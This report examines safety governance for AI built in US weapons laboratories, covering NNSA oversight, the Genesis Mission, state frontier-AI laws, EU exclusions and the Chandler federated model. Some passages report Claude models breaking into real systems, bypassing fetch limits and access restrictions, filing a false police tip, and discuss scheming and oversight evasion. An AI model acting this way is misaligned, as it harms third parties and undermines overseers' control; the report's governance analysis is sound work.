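# Safety governance for AI built inside government weapons and security laboratories

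## Government laboratories and the AI they use

Government laboratories for nuclear weapons, defence and intelligence now build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Some of their systems are narrow tools for physics or engineering. Others are language models like those companies sell to the public, but run on closed networks that hold weapons data. Safety governance covers who tests such a system, who reviews the testers and who can stop its use. Companies that develop frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available) face a growing number of rules on these points, and many publish safety frameworks, which tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Most of the rules exclude AI inside government or otherwise do not apply to it.

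A weapons laboratory designs or maintains weapons for a government. The United States has three nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosive, and Sandia, with sites in both states, engineers most of the rest of the warhead. A security laboratory, such as Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, builds technology for intelligence, cyber or defence agencies. The two categories overlap, since all three American weapons laboratories also work for intelligence and defence agencies.

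### Who owns and supervises the weapons laboratories

The federal government owns the three laboratories and hires contractors to run them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, represents the government in this arrangement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts eight NNSA laboratories and production plants run this way. The government pays the contractor's costs plus a fee, and the scientists are the contractor's employees, not civil servants. Lawrence Livermore National Security took over Livermore in 2007, a Honeywell subsidiary took over Sandia in 2017, and Triad National Security, a partnership that includes the University of California, took over Los Alamos in 2018. Each laboratory is also a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which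 works almost wholly for its government sponsor and in return has access to information that an ordinary contractor would not.

NNSA keeps a field office at each laboratory, where federal staff administer the contract, approve the safety case for hazardous nuclear work and grade the contractor's performance. Headquarters in Washington sets programmes, budgets and policy under the Secretary of Energy. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) describes NNSA as "semiautonomous". The term reflects the 1999 law that created the agency, under which its staff and contractors answer to only two officials in the department, the Secretary and the NNSA Administrator. An AI policy written by the department's chief information officer therefore binds a weapons laboratory only through the Secretary or the Administrator.

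NNSA's budget request for 2027 pays for 1,992 federal staff to oversee the whole enterprise, while the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts employment at the laboratories, plants and sites at about 60,000. That is roughly one overseer for every thirty people, across plutonium, explosives, construction, security and everything else. Field offices therefore rely on the contractor's own system of internal checks, and their job becomes judging whether that system works. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) examined this arrangement in the department's nuclear cleanup office. The field offices there had taken steps to judge whether contractors' systems were effective, but neither the department nor the cleanup office had defined "effective" or set criteria for it. The audit did not cover NNSA or AI. Still, part of that gap is department-wide, and it seems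 unlikely that supervisors have a clearer standard for language models than for internal checks they have relied on for years.

### Secrecy and what it does to a model

US executive orders classify information by how much its release would harm national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Separately, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons "Restricted Data" from the moment they exist, without an official having to classify them. The two systems can apply together, which is why the cloud service that NNSA (2026) set up with Amazon Web Services is labeled Secret/Restricted Data. A model trained on such material has to be handled as if it contained the material, because nobody can show that its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) will not reproduce it.

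A clearance establishes that a person is trustworthy enough for a level of classified information. To see a particular document at that level, the person must also meet the need-to-know rule, which requires the holder of the information to decide that they need it for an authorised task. This rule is hard to apply to language models because training blends all the documents together, so a user entitled to a tenth of them may be able to extract the rest. A laboratory can train separate models for separate groups, or keep the documents outside the model and let it retrieve only those the user may read. The rule also reduces the number of possible safety reviewers, since an expert with the right clearance still needs someone inside to agree that the review is necessary.

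Special access programs further restrict access to information that officials consider exceptionally vulnerable. Only a few officials can create one, including the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and they must find that the normal rules for that classification level do not protect the information well enough. In practice, a program keeps a list of the named people who have access. Congress receives reports on these programs, though sometimes only a few members see them. Most cleared staff at a laboratory would not know whether an AI project inside such a program had been tested thoroughly or at all.

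Federal law defines a national security system as a computer system that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence, for cryptologic work, for commanding forces, as an integral part of a weapon, or for something else critical to a military or intelligence mission. That last category excludes payroll and similar office software. A system also qualifies if it must protect classified information at all times, so a weapons laboratory's classified network qualifies regardless of what runs on it. Many federal computing and AI rules do not apply to national security systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes the binding security standards for civilian systems, but a separate interagency committee sets those for national security systems, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) acts as national manager.

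### Three ways a model gets in

A laboratory can train its own model, adapt someone else's, or run a vendor's model unchanged. Outside observers know of no public rule that assigns responsibility for safety in each of these cases, so they have to infer it from who holds the weights, who can see the data and who can change the system.

When a laboratory trains its own model, as the three weapons laboratories did with a language model called Chandler, it carries nearly all the responsibility. It chooses the data, runs the training and keeps the weights. It can examine every intermediate version, which no customer of a commercial developer can do, and it can shut the model down without asking anyone. But it has no outside developer to supply a safety framework and a record of earlier tests. The field office and NNSA headquarters see only the evidence the laboratory gives them, unless they have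 the staff and computing power to produce their own.

Laboratories usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. Responsibility for safety is easiest to lose track of at this stage. The vendor's test results for the original model cannot be relied on for the new version, because further training can weaken a model's refusals and other safeguards even when the new data are harmless. The laboratory, in turn, may know little about how the original was trained. If the added data are classified, so are the new weights, and the vendor's safety team can repeat its tests only with cleared staff and permission. The problem is greater when a model's weights are openly published, because a laboratory can download and tune it without any contract that obliges the original developer to help.

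When a laboratory uses an unchanged commercial model, the vendor's tests cover the same weights but not the laboratory's installation. The laboratory decides which documents the model can read, which software it can operate, and whether it may take many steps without a person approving each one. Vendors commonly monitor their public services for misuse, but on an isolated network they can see only what the contract and their staff's clearances allow.

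When an agency relies on a vendor's model, someone outside the agency can cut off its access. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). A laboratory that holds its own model's weights has no such external off-switch.

### The Genesis Mission and NNSA's request to industry

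The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, now pushes all three routes forward. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares the mission to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Secretary of Energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers, cloud computing, federal scientific data and automated laboratories. Researchers are to use the platform to train scientific foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many uses) and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and run parts of the research. The Secretary had 90 days to list the available computing resources, 120 to pick initial data and models, and 270 to try to show the platform working on at least one national challenge.

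The Genesis Mission has included weapons work from the start. A Department of Energy (2026) presentation lists NNSA's laboratories among the builders of the core platform, and the department's *Genesis Mission* list of national challenges includes one on nuclear deterrence. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the two laboratories lead 13 projects between them. The subjects it names are largely civilian, including fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Livermore leads ten more projects and takes part in another 19. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore, argues that the laboratory's mix of classified data, experimental facilities and computing calls for close public attention. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced that it had used AI, supercomputing and 3D printing to develop and build Aires Tide, a proof-of-concept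 flight test vehicle, much faster than usual.

The order requires compliance with classification rules, cybersecurity standards, supply-chain checks and strict vetting of everyone who uses the platform. These measures control who can access the platform and what leaves it. The order does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, look for behaviour its developers did not intend, or have people outside the programme review such tests. The annual report to the President must cover the platform's status, integration, users, research results, partnerships and further needs, but it need not cover incidents or evaluations. Other rules could still fill these gaps, since the order operates alongside existing law. LawAI, a legal research institute, saw the order as an opportunity to modernise oversight of research with both civilian and harmful uses.

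Within a week, on 1 December 2025, NNSA published a request for information, a document that asks companies and researchers for ideas and awards no contract. NNSA (2025) named four areas of interest: classified AI development and deployment, the preparation of training data, model development, and partnerships. One stated purpose was "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines". Replies were due by 23 January 2026. According to an outline of NNSA's *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (2025) on a contract-listing site, the agency wanted to hear about fine-tuning, training and deploying models in classified settings, cloud platforms for AI agents, and ways to combine general-purpose models with specialised ones that use NNSA's data. The outline discusses governance in terms of shared data and legal compliance, and does not mention testing for dangerous behaviour.

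NNSA also announced that it wants partnerships to develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering", an aim that would draw attention at any commercial developer. In AI safety, self-improvement usually means AI that designs or trains more capable successors, while people become less and less able to follow the changes. Here the phrase probably means something less worrying. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains it as a loop in which a model helps design an experiment or simulation, a supercomputer runs it, and the results become training data for the next version. The phrase comes from the budget law of 2025 and also appears in the Department of Energy's *Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), a parallel request from the department's Office of Science.

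NNSA's announcement gives no definition, so the stronger meaning is still possible. Even the loop creates a problem for oversight, because a test certifies only one version of a model. If the model retrains on its own results every few weeks, somebody must decide how much change requires a new test, and neither the order nor the announcement assigns that decision to anyone.

### Money and machines

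Published budgets give a rough sense of scale. The table draws on the Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which adds up AI spending across the department, and on the department's *Budget in Brief* (2026) for NNSA's total. The line for weapons simulation and computing comes from the weapons budget. Each US fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year.

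| $ million | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA, all spending | 24,135 | 25,404 | 32,802 |
| NNSA, AI | 175.6 | 282.6 | 224.7 |
| of which weapons | 118.3 | 219.8 | 161.6 |
| of which nonproliferation | 47.9 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| of which naval reactors | 9.4 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| NNSA, weapons simulation and computing | 850.0 | 866.0 | 909.8 |
| Energy Department, AI in total | 769.0 | 888.9 | 1,969.0 |

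AI accounts for about one per cent of NNSA's funding, and the 2027 request would cut AI funding while raising the agency's total by 29 per cent. The 2025 budget law separately gave NNSA $115 million for AI in nuclear security missions. It also provided $150 million for civilian AI science, according to IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*. It is unclear from the table whether the 2026 figure includes any of the $115 million. If it does, the apparent cut may only reflect the end of a one-off payment.

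The budget describes what the money buys in a few lines. The weapons programme is in the second year of pilot projects called AI for Nuclear Security, and it plans to validate them and move several into early production use. The nonproliferation programme pays for a repeatable method of evaluating how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability. This work evaluates other people's AI, not the department's own. The same budget would cut funding for the department's inspector general, its internal auditor and investigator, by 14 per cent to $77.4 million.

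The large jump in the Department of Energy's total comes from a $1.2 billion request for a new office to run Genesis and support AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, which are civilian science laboratories (*Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification*). Without that item, the department's AI request would be lower than the year before. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers of Congress have rejected it. A Senate draft would give Genesis at most about $467.8 million. Until Congress agrees on a budget, the laboratories run on 2026 funding under a stopgap that expires on 11 December.

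Meanwhile, about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion in additional funding, and industry has committed another $2.5 billion, much of it as computing time and access to models. Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) reported that the Department of Energy made a further $159 million in second-phase awards in October. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reported that Genesis took on 297 projects in its first year.

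The best-known machine on the weapons side is El Capitan at Livermore. It has about 44,500 processors and was ranked the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024, at 1.74 exaflops (1.74 billion billion calculations a second). Mission and Vision, which will succeed the current Los Alamos machines, should be fully in service in 2027 and 2028. NNSA (2026) described them as suited to both simulation and AI agents but did not give their speeds.

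### How far behind the frontier

Few public measurements compare state-built models with commercial ones, but indirect evidence points to a wide gap. El Capitan is ranked on the high-precision arithmetic that physics needs, while the company xAI already had around 100,000 chips in a single cluster for training AI by late 2024. NNSA's yearly AI budget has to cover research, hardware and dozens of applications, and would not pay for a serious attempt at a frontier model. The agency also asks industry for models, and Los Alamos runs OpenAI's on its Venado supercomputer. CSIS likewise describes frontier AI as a technology that private firms have driven, unlike nuclear weapons or the early internet.

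Much of the AI in weapons work is built for narrow tasks. The Department of Energy's *AI* overview of NNSA's work gives the example of surrogate models, which learn to imitate a slow simulation and return an approximate answer quickly. A surrogate can be wrong about physics, with serious results, but it cannot deceive its operators. Someone could fairly conclude that safety concerns about frontier AI have little to do with these laboratories.

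That conclusion depends on the models remaining weak and built in-house. Government computing is growing, and a secret programme could use more of it than published budgets show, although there is no public evidence that one does. The data matter more than the computing power, because commercial developers try to keep detailed weapons knowledge out of their models' answers, whereas a weapons laboratory may want that knowledge in the model. A system well below the frontier in general ability could then be more dangerous than any public one if its weights leaked or the wrong person gained access. CSIS notes that the classified networks are isolated but that much of the surrounding work, including AI training and data preparation, often happens in less restricted spaces.

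Adapted models weaken the case further, because a laboratory that fine-tunes a frontier model starts from the vendor's level of capability, regardless of what its own researchers could have built. It also adds data the vendor has never seen. The gap between Chandler and the best commercial model does not show how capable or risky such a system is. Its risks would depend on which model NNSA could license and how the laboratory then changed it.

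## Rules for commercial AI developers and their exclusions for government

California and New York have written into law much of what leading AI companies had already promised in their safety frameworks. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

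The two acts, together with what companies publish, support six expectations of a frontier developer. The developer should test for dangerous capabilities against stated thresholds, test for unintended behaviour, protect the model's weights, let people who did not build the model review it, report incidents while protecting staff who raise concerns, and give someone the authority to halt.

### What each expectation is for

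SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk" and to assess its models against them. The bill defines this as the risk that a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

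Capability tests are meant to show a developer what its model can do before other people have it. Stating the thresholds in advance makes them harder to move once an expensive model exceeds one. A weapons laboratory could not simply copy a company's thresholds, because it may want the weapons knowledge that companies treat as a warning sign. It would need to limit who can use that capability and set ordinary thresholds for abilities it does not want, such as hacking.

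A model may also cause harm that nobody asked for. Scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend, is the hardest case to detect because such a model could behave well whenever it recognised a test. SB 53 does not separately require tests for scheming, but it counts evasion of control as a catastrophic risk and requires large developers to manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Companies have gone further than the law requires. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 included the company's first detailed alignment assessment, which looked for a wide range of unintended tendencies. In a separate risk report,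 Anthropic (2025) argued that its models of that summer posed no significant "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that a model's own actions contribute to a later catastrophe. These tests are still unreliable. After Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

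Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against outsiders and their own staff. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for weights, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, judged that no company then met even the third, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Weapons laboratories probably meet this expectation better than any of the others, because they have isolated networks and cleared staff.

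Outside reviewers are meant to catch what the builders overlook or have reason to play down. On outside review, the state laws require a large developer only to describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how much they took part in assessing a new model. A company that truthfully reported almost no outside involvement would seem to comply. Executive Order 14409, which provides for classified government testing of company models, is part of a separate federal effort.

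Incident reports let other developers and officials learn from a failure before it happens again, and protected channels for staff make it harder for managers to hide one. In California, employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents can take serious concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and update the person who used it every month. They must share the reports with officers and directors each quarter, except anyone accused in the report.

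Under the legal definition of an incident, theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model containing weapons data, the theft alone would not meet this definition, even though it might be the worst AI incident a weapons laboratory could suffer.

The authority to halt, without which a bad test result changes nothing, has the weakest basis in law. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how safety assessments factor into its decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but no state official can order a stop on safety grounds. New York forbids a large developer to operate without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership and contacts, not test results. The decision to halt therefore rests with the companies, which also bear its cost. Axios' *Anthropic paused some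 AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both paused some training and releases, though neither has stopped development. These pauses show that a partial halt is practical.

The law regulates disclosure more than safety levels. A developer writes and publishes its own framework and is liable for violating it, so a vague framework is easier to comply with.

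### European exclusions

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes military and security work from the Act's scope. Its first part, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, preserves the member states' powers over national security. The second excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Both parts apply regardless of the type of entity doing the work, so a private contractor running a state weapons laboratory would get the same exclusion as a ministry. The official reasons, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, are that the EU treaties reserve national security to the member states and that public international law is the better framework for military AI.

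Whether the exclusion applies depends largely on the word "exclusively". France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, designs the country's nuclear warheads and also does civilian energy research. If it used a language model only for warhead work, the Act would not apply. If it also gave the model to its reactor engineers, the exclusion would probably no longer apply, although the Act separately exempts AI built solely for scientific research. A company that sells the same model to banks and defence ministries keeps its ordinary duties for that model, but those duties do not give a regulator access to what a ministry does with it on a closed network.

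An article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, argues that the exclusion is hard to reconcile with EU case law. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020, in cases about bulk telephone data, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security. The article adds that national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which the Act does cover. A future ruling could narrow the exclusion, but this would matter most for surveillance and policing, because warhead design is so clearly a defence activity. The exclusion still stands in late 2026, according to the compliance vendor Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, while the duties for the Act's main list of high-risk uses now start only on 2 December 2027.

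The Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, applies under Article 3 to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, a description that fits a contractor-operated laboratory. Three later paragraphs exclude most of what such a laboratory does. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It excludes national defence without any such condition.

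The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it that month. The convention binds a state only after ratification, and even then it would not cover nuclear weapons work.

### The California and New York definitions

The two American state laws have no general military exclusion. Both cover a "person" who trains a frontier model, defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The New York column below follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

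| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | over $500 million annual revenue, with affiliates | same |
| Meaning of "person" | no definition in the chapter | companies, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization" |
| Where the model must be | no clause | developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Federal contracts | the act yields where it strictly conflicts with one | no clause |
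| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| New protections for staff | yes | none |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's wording clearly excludes government agencies. California's is unclear, but a state generally cannot regulate the federal government without the consent of Congress, so neither state's law applies to NNSA itself. Federal agencies instead follow presidential directives such as NSPM-11, the 2026 memorandum on AI in national security agencies. The contractors that run the laboratories are in a different position because they are nongovernmental organisations.

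Both states' definitions of catastrophic risk exclude risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". A company that trains a frontier model and sells it to the Pentagon still needs a framework, but the framework need not address what the Pentagon lawfully does with the model. New York also exempts a state-backed project outside defence, the computing consortium Empire AI.

The New York act could matter to NNSA in one place, the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory near Schenectady, New York, which a contractor runs for the naval reactors programme. If the weapons laboratories shared a large enough model with Knolls, the model would be operating partly in New York.

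Both acts face federal opposition. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Overriding a state statute takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, not just an executive order.

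### Would SB 53 cover Livermore's contractor?

Livermore's contractor, Lawrence Livermore National Security, is a private limited liability company and would almost certainly count as a person under SB 53. Whether it is a frontier developer depends on how much computing it has used.

Livermore's El Capitan could reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 80 days of AI training. This estimate assumes that its 44,500 processors run at a third of their rated speed, which is typical for large training runs. The chipmaker AMD rates each processor at about 980 trillion operations a second in a format suited to training. At the machine's ranked speed, 10^26 operations would take about 22 months, but the ranking uses slower, more precise arithmetic than training needs. Livermore could therefore cross the threshold only by taking the whole machine away from weapons simulation for nearly three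 months. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

Fine-tuning a commercial frontier model would be far cheaper. Under SB 53, the computing used to train the original model counts toward the threshold that makes the tuned version a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing. On the natural reading, a laboratory that adds a small amount of training to someone else's model has a frontier model but is not a frontier developer. This is the most likely way for a weapons laboratory to acquire a very capable system, and the act would not cover it.

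If Livermore trained a model above the threshold, the revenue test would probably not exempt the contractor. The government spends roughly $3 billion a year at the laboratory, and most of it passes through the contractor as reimbursed costs. The act does not define gross revenue, so the contractor could argue that only its much smaller fee counts. Even then, the affiliate rule would add the revenue of anyone who controls the company. Its leading partners are the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel, and each has revenue well above $500 million. If only the fee counted and neither partner was found to control the contractor, it would still have the lighter duties of an ordinary frontier developer, such as reporting incidents, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

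SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity would remove a model's intended use in weapons design from the contractor's risk assessments. Whether it would also remove theft of the weights or a model evading control is less clear, since neither is something the government lawfully does. SB 53 also yields to a federal contract, but only where it "strictly conflicts" with the contract's terms. The security terms would forbid the contractor to send classified assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives these reports, and the Atomic Energy Act separately restricts disclosure of nuclear weapons data. An unclassified summary might create no conflict, because SB 53 allows redactions for national security. The Energy Department's standard terms for its laboratories also require the contractor to follow applicable state law.

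The last obstacle is the Constitution, which bars states from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it or its contractors. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for federal contract workers at Hanford, a former plutonium production site, to claim workers' compensation. The law singled out people who worked for the federal government, directly or through contractors, and so imposed costs on the government that other employers did not bear.

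SB 53 has no such flaw, since it applies the same thresholds to everyone. The ruling therefore gives Livermore's contractor no blanket immunity, but it does mean California could hardly close the gap with a statute aimed at weapons laboratories. Even a neutral rule can fail in California if it gives the state control over federal operations. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the federal appeals court for the region ruled against a state ban on private detention centres because the ban would have let California control a federal operation through its contractors. An order to stop using a model in weapons work would probably fail for the same reason, though a requirement to publish an unclassified safety framework would have a better chance.

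SB 53 most likely does not cover Livermore today because its models fall below the law's computing threshold, not because of any immunity. If a future model crossed that threshold, the contractor would owe some real duties, but lawyers would dispute which ones for years.

### Models that are never released

Many rules for AI take effect when a developer releases a model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when a developer instead deploys a system internally, which they define as making it available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and possibly never to release them.

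SB 53 requires a transparency report before or when a developer "deploys" a model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party. If the developer never does so, the report is never due, however powerful the model becomes. Similarly, the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when the developer puts the model on the market.

SB 53's narrow definition of "deploy" is a drafting choice. Stix and Pistillo's team reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, both passed and proposed, and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release. Some definitions expressly include internal use. SB 53 partly makes up for its narrow definition by requiring a large developer's framework to cover internal use and requiring the developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of the resulting catastrophic risk, normally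 every three months. The computing threshold and the exclusion for federal activity would exempt a weapons laboratory from most of these requirements.

Passing a finished model from one laboratory to another could count as deployment under SB 53. Different contractors run Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, so each is arguably a third party to the others, even though from the government's point of view the model never left its own network. The act makes an exception for sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it.

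Stix and colleagues worry about two outcomes in particular. A company might unknowingly use a scheming AI system for AI research, where the system could gain access and resources undetected, or a small group might accumulate great power without outsiders noticing. Their paper is about companies, and in a footnote they set aside the possibility that companies merge with government projects, adding that many of the same concerns would remain.

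A state weapons laboratory seems a purer case of internal AI use than the companies the paper studied, because a company eventually wants customers and the laboratory may never release anything. The paper recommends tiered access to internal systems, which resembles existing clearance and need-to-know rules. Those rules govern which people see which information, but they do little about an AI agent that has legitimate access and does something its operators did not intend. For that risk, the paper recommends testing for scheming before internal use begins, having a dedicated team and board oversee that use, and sharing the test results with cleared staff and relevant agencies.

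Regulation starts earlier in some industries, including work with dangerous pathogens. American rules on the most dangerous pathogens apply to anyone who possesses them, including federal laboratories. A similar rule for AI could take effect when an organisation holds a sufficiently capable model, whether or not it releases the model.

### What Anthropic disclosed and what a laboratory could

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) is an example of voluntary disclosure about models in testing and internal use. It describes four kinds of incident, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool.

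Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 gave police a false tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic rated the impact as minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). None of the four kinds of unintended action, as Anthropic describes them, appears to meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which generally requires injury, catastrophic harm or deception of the developer.

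Anthropic's September report on the break-ins shows why a first account is not enough. The company had searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents. It later discovered that it had missed some runs, found a fourth incident among them, and widened the search to 481 million records, where it found nothing else as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed that they were attacking a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned selectively in favour of carrying on. It published the full record of the most worrying run and gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access to further records and to employees, who were free to share confidential information. At a laboratory where only a few cleared people can see the records, the July account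 might well have gone uncorrected.

State bodies can also publish reports of safety incidents. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's centre for testing frontier models, reported an incident in its own tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice then but no longer is, so its report was partly an admission about its own methods. However, the institute was testing a company's model on a simulated network, and no weapons data was involved.

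To match these disclosures, a weapons laboratory would have to publish roughly how many general-purpose models it runs and whether it trained, adapted or licensed them. It would also have to state which dangers it tests for, who outside the project reviews the results, and who can suspend a model. After an incident, it would have to report what kind of action the model took, how staff found out, the consequences, and what has changed since. Little of this would require disclosing weapons data. Anthropic's report is useful even though it withholds the names of the affected organisations and many technical details.

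Other material would have to stay classified, including scores on weapons tasks and records of runs that contain design information. SB 53's redaction rules are a workable model. A developer that redacts a document must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy permits, and must keep the full version for five years. From 2027 California will also publish yearly incident figures, anonymised and combined across developers. NNSA could do the same across its eight laboratories and plants, although with so few models in use a combined figure might reveal which model had failed.

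## Chandler, a language model trained by three US weapons laboratories

Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore trained a language model together, called Chandler. They have explained how they built it but have published much less about how they tested it. Sandia Lab News announced the prototype in *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* in December 2025, after about a year of work. Sandia led the project, and NNSA paid for it through Advanced Simulation and Computing, its weapons supercomputing programme.

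Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project, told the newsletter that commercial models often answered NNSA's questions poorly. The relevant data sit inside the laboratories, so no commercial developer had trained on them. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) explains that letting a model look up documents was of limited use because the laboratories cannot easily share them, so a model at Sandia could not look up a report held at Livermore. The team wanted to share what a model could learn from the documents without moving them. Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* says the purpose is to support nuclear deterrence work, particularly by shortening weapon modernisation, which takes more than a decade.

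Chandler appears to be an adapted version of an existing model, though the laboratories did all the added training themselves. Carlson lists the base models as Meta's openly published Llama 3 family, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters (weights), and later a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The team trained these models further on new documents, using the same task as in their original training: predicting the next piece of text. Neither Carlson nor Sandia Lab News identifies which base model became Chandler.

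For the first trials, the team used about two billion tokens (words or parts of words) from scientific papers posted on the public archive arXiv after Llama 3's training data ended, so the models had not seen them. The second data set came from the laboratories' own files. The three laboratories contributed unequal amounts, and Sandia's first contribution was about 150 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 15 trillion tokens, 100,000 times as many as Sandia supplied. Chandler's general ability must therefore come almost entirely from its base model, and its specialised knowledge from the laboratories.

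### How federated training works

Federated training lets several organisations train one model while each keeps its own data. A central server sends every laboratory the same starting weights. Each laboratory trains its copy on its own documents, which changes the weights slightly differently at each site, and sends the changed weights back. The server averages the three sets and sends out the result to start the next round. NVIDIA's *Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* shows that a participant's software only has to receive weights, train the model and send weights back. The trials on public papers ran for eight rounds.

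Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilots to Production*, trace the method to a 2017 paper by McMahan and colleagues. In its usual form, called federated averaging, each participant's result counts in proportion to how much data it trained on. For any single weight w, with n standing for the amount of data at each of three sites, the new value is:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

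Suppose, using invented numbers, that the three laboratories hold 100 million, 300 million and 600 million tokens. One weight starts the round at 0.30, and local training moves it to 0.20 at the first laboratory, 0.50 at the second and 0.40 at the third. The server computes 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.41, and all three laboratories start the next round from that value. The server does the same calculation for every weight in the model.

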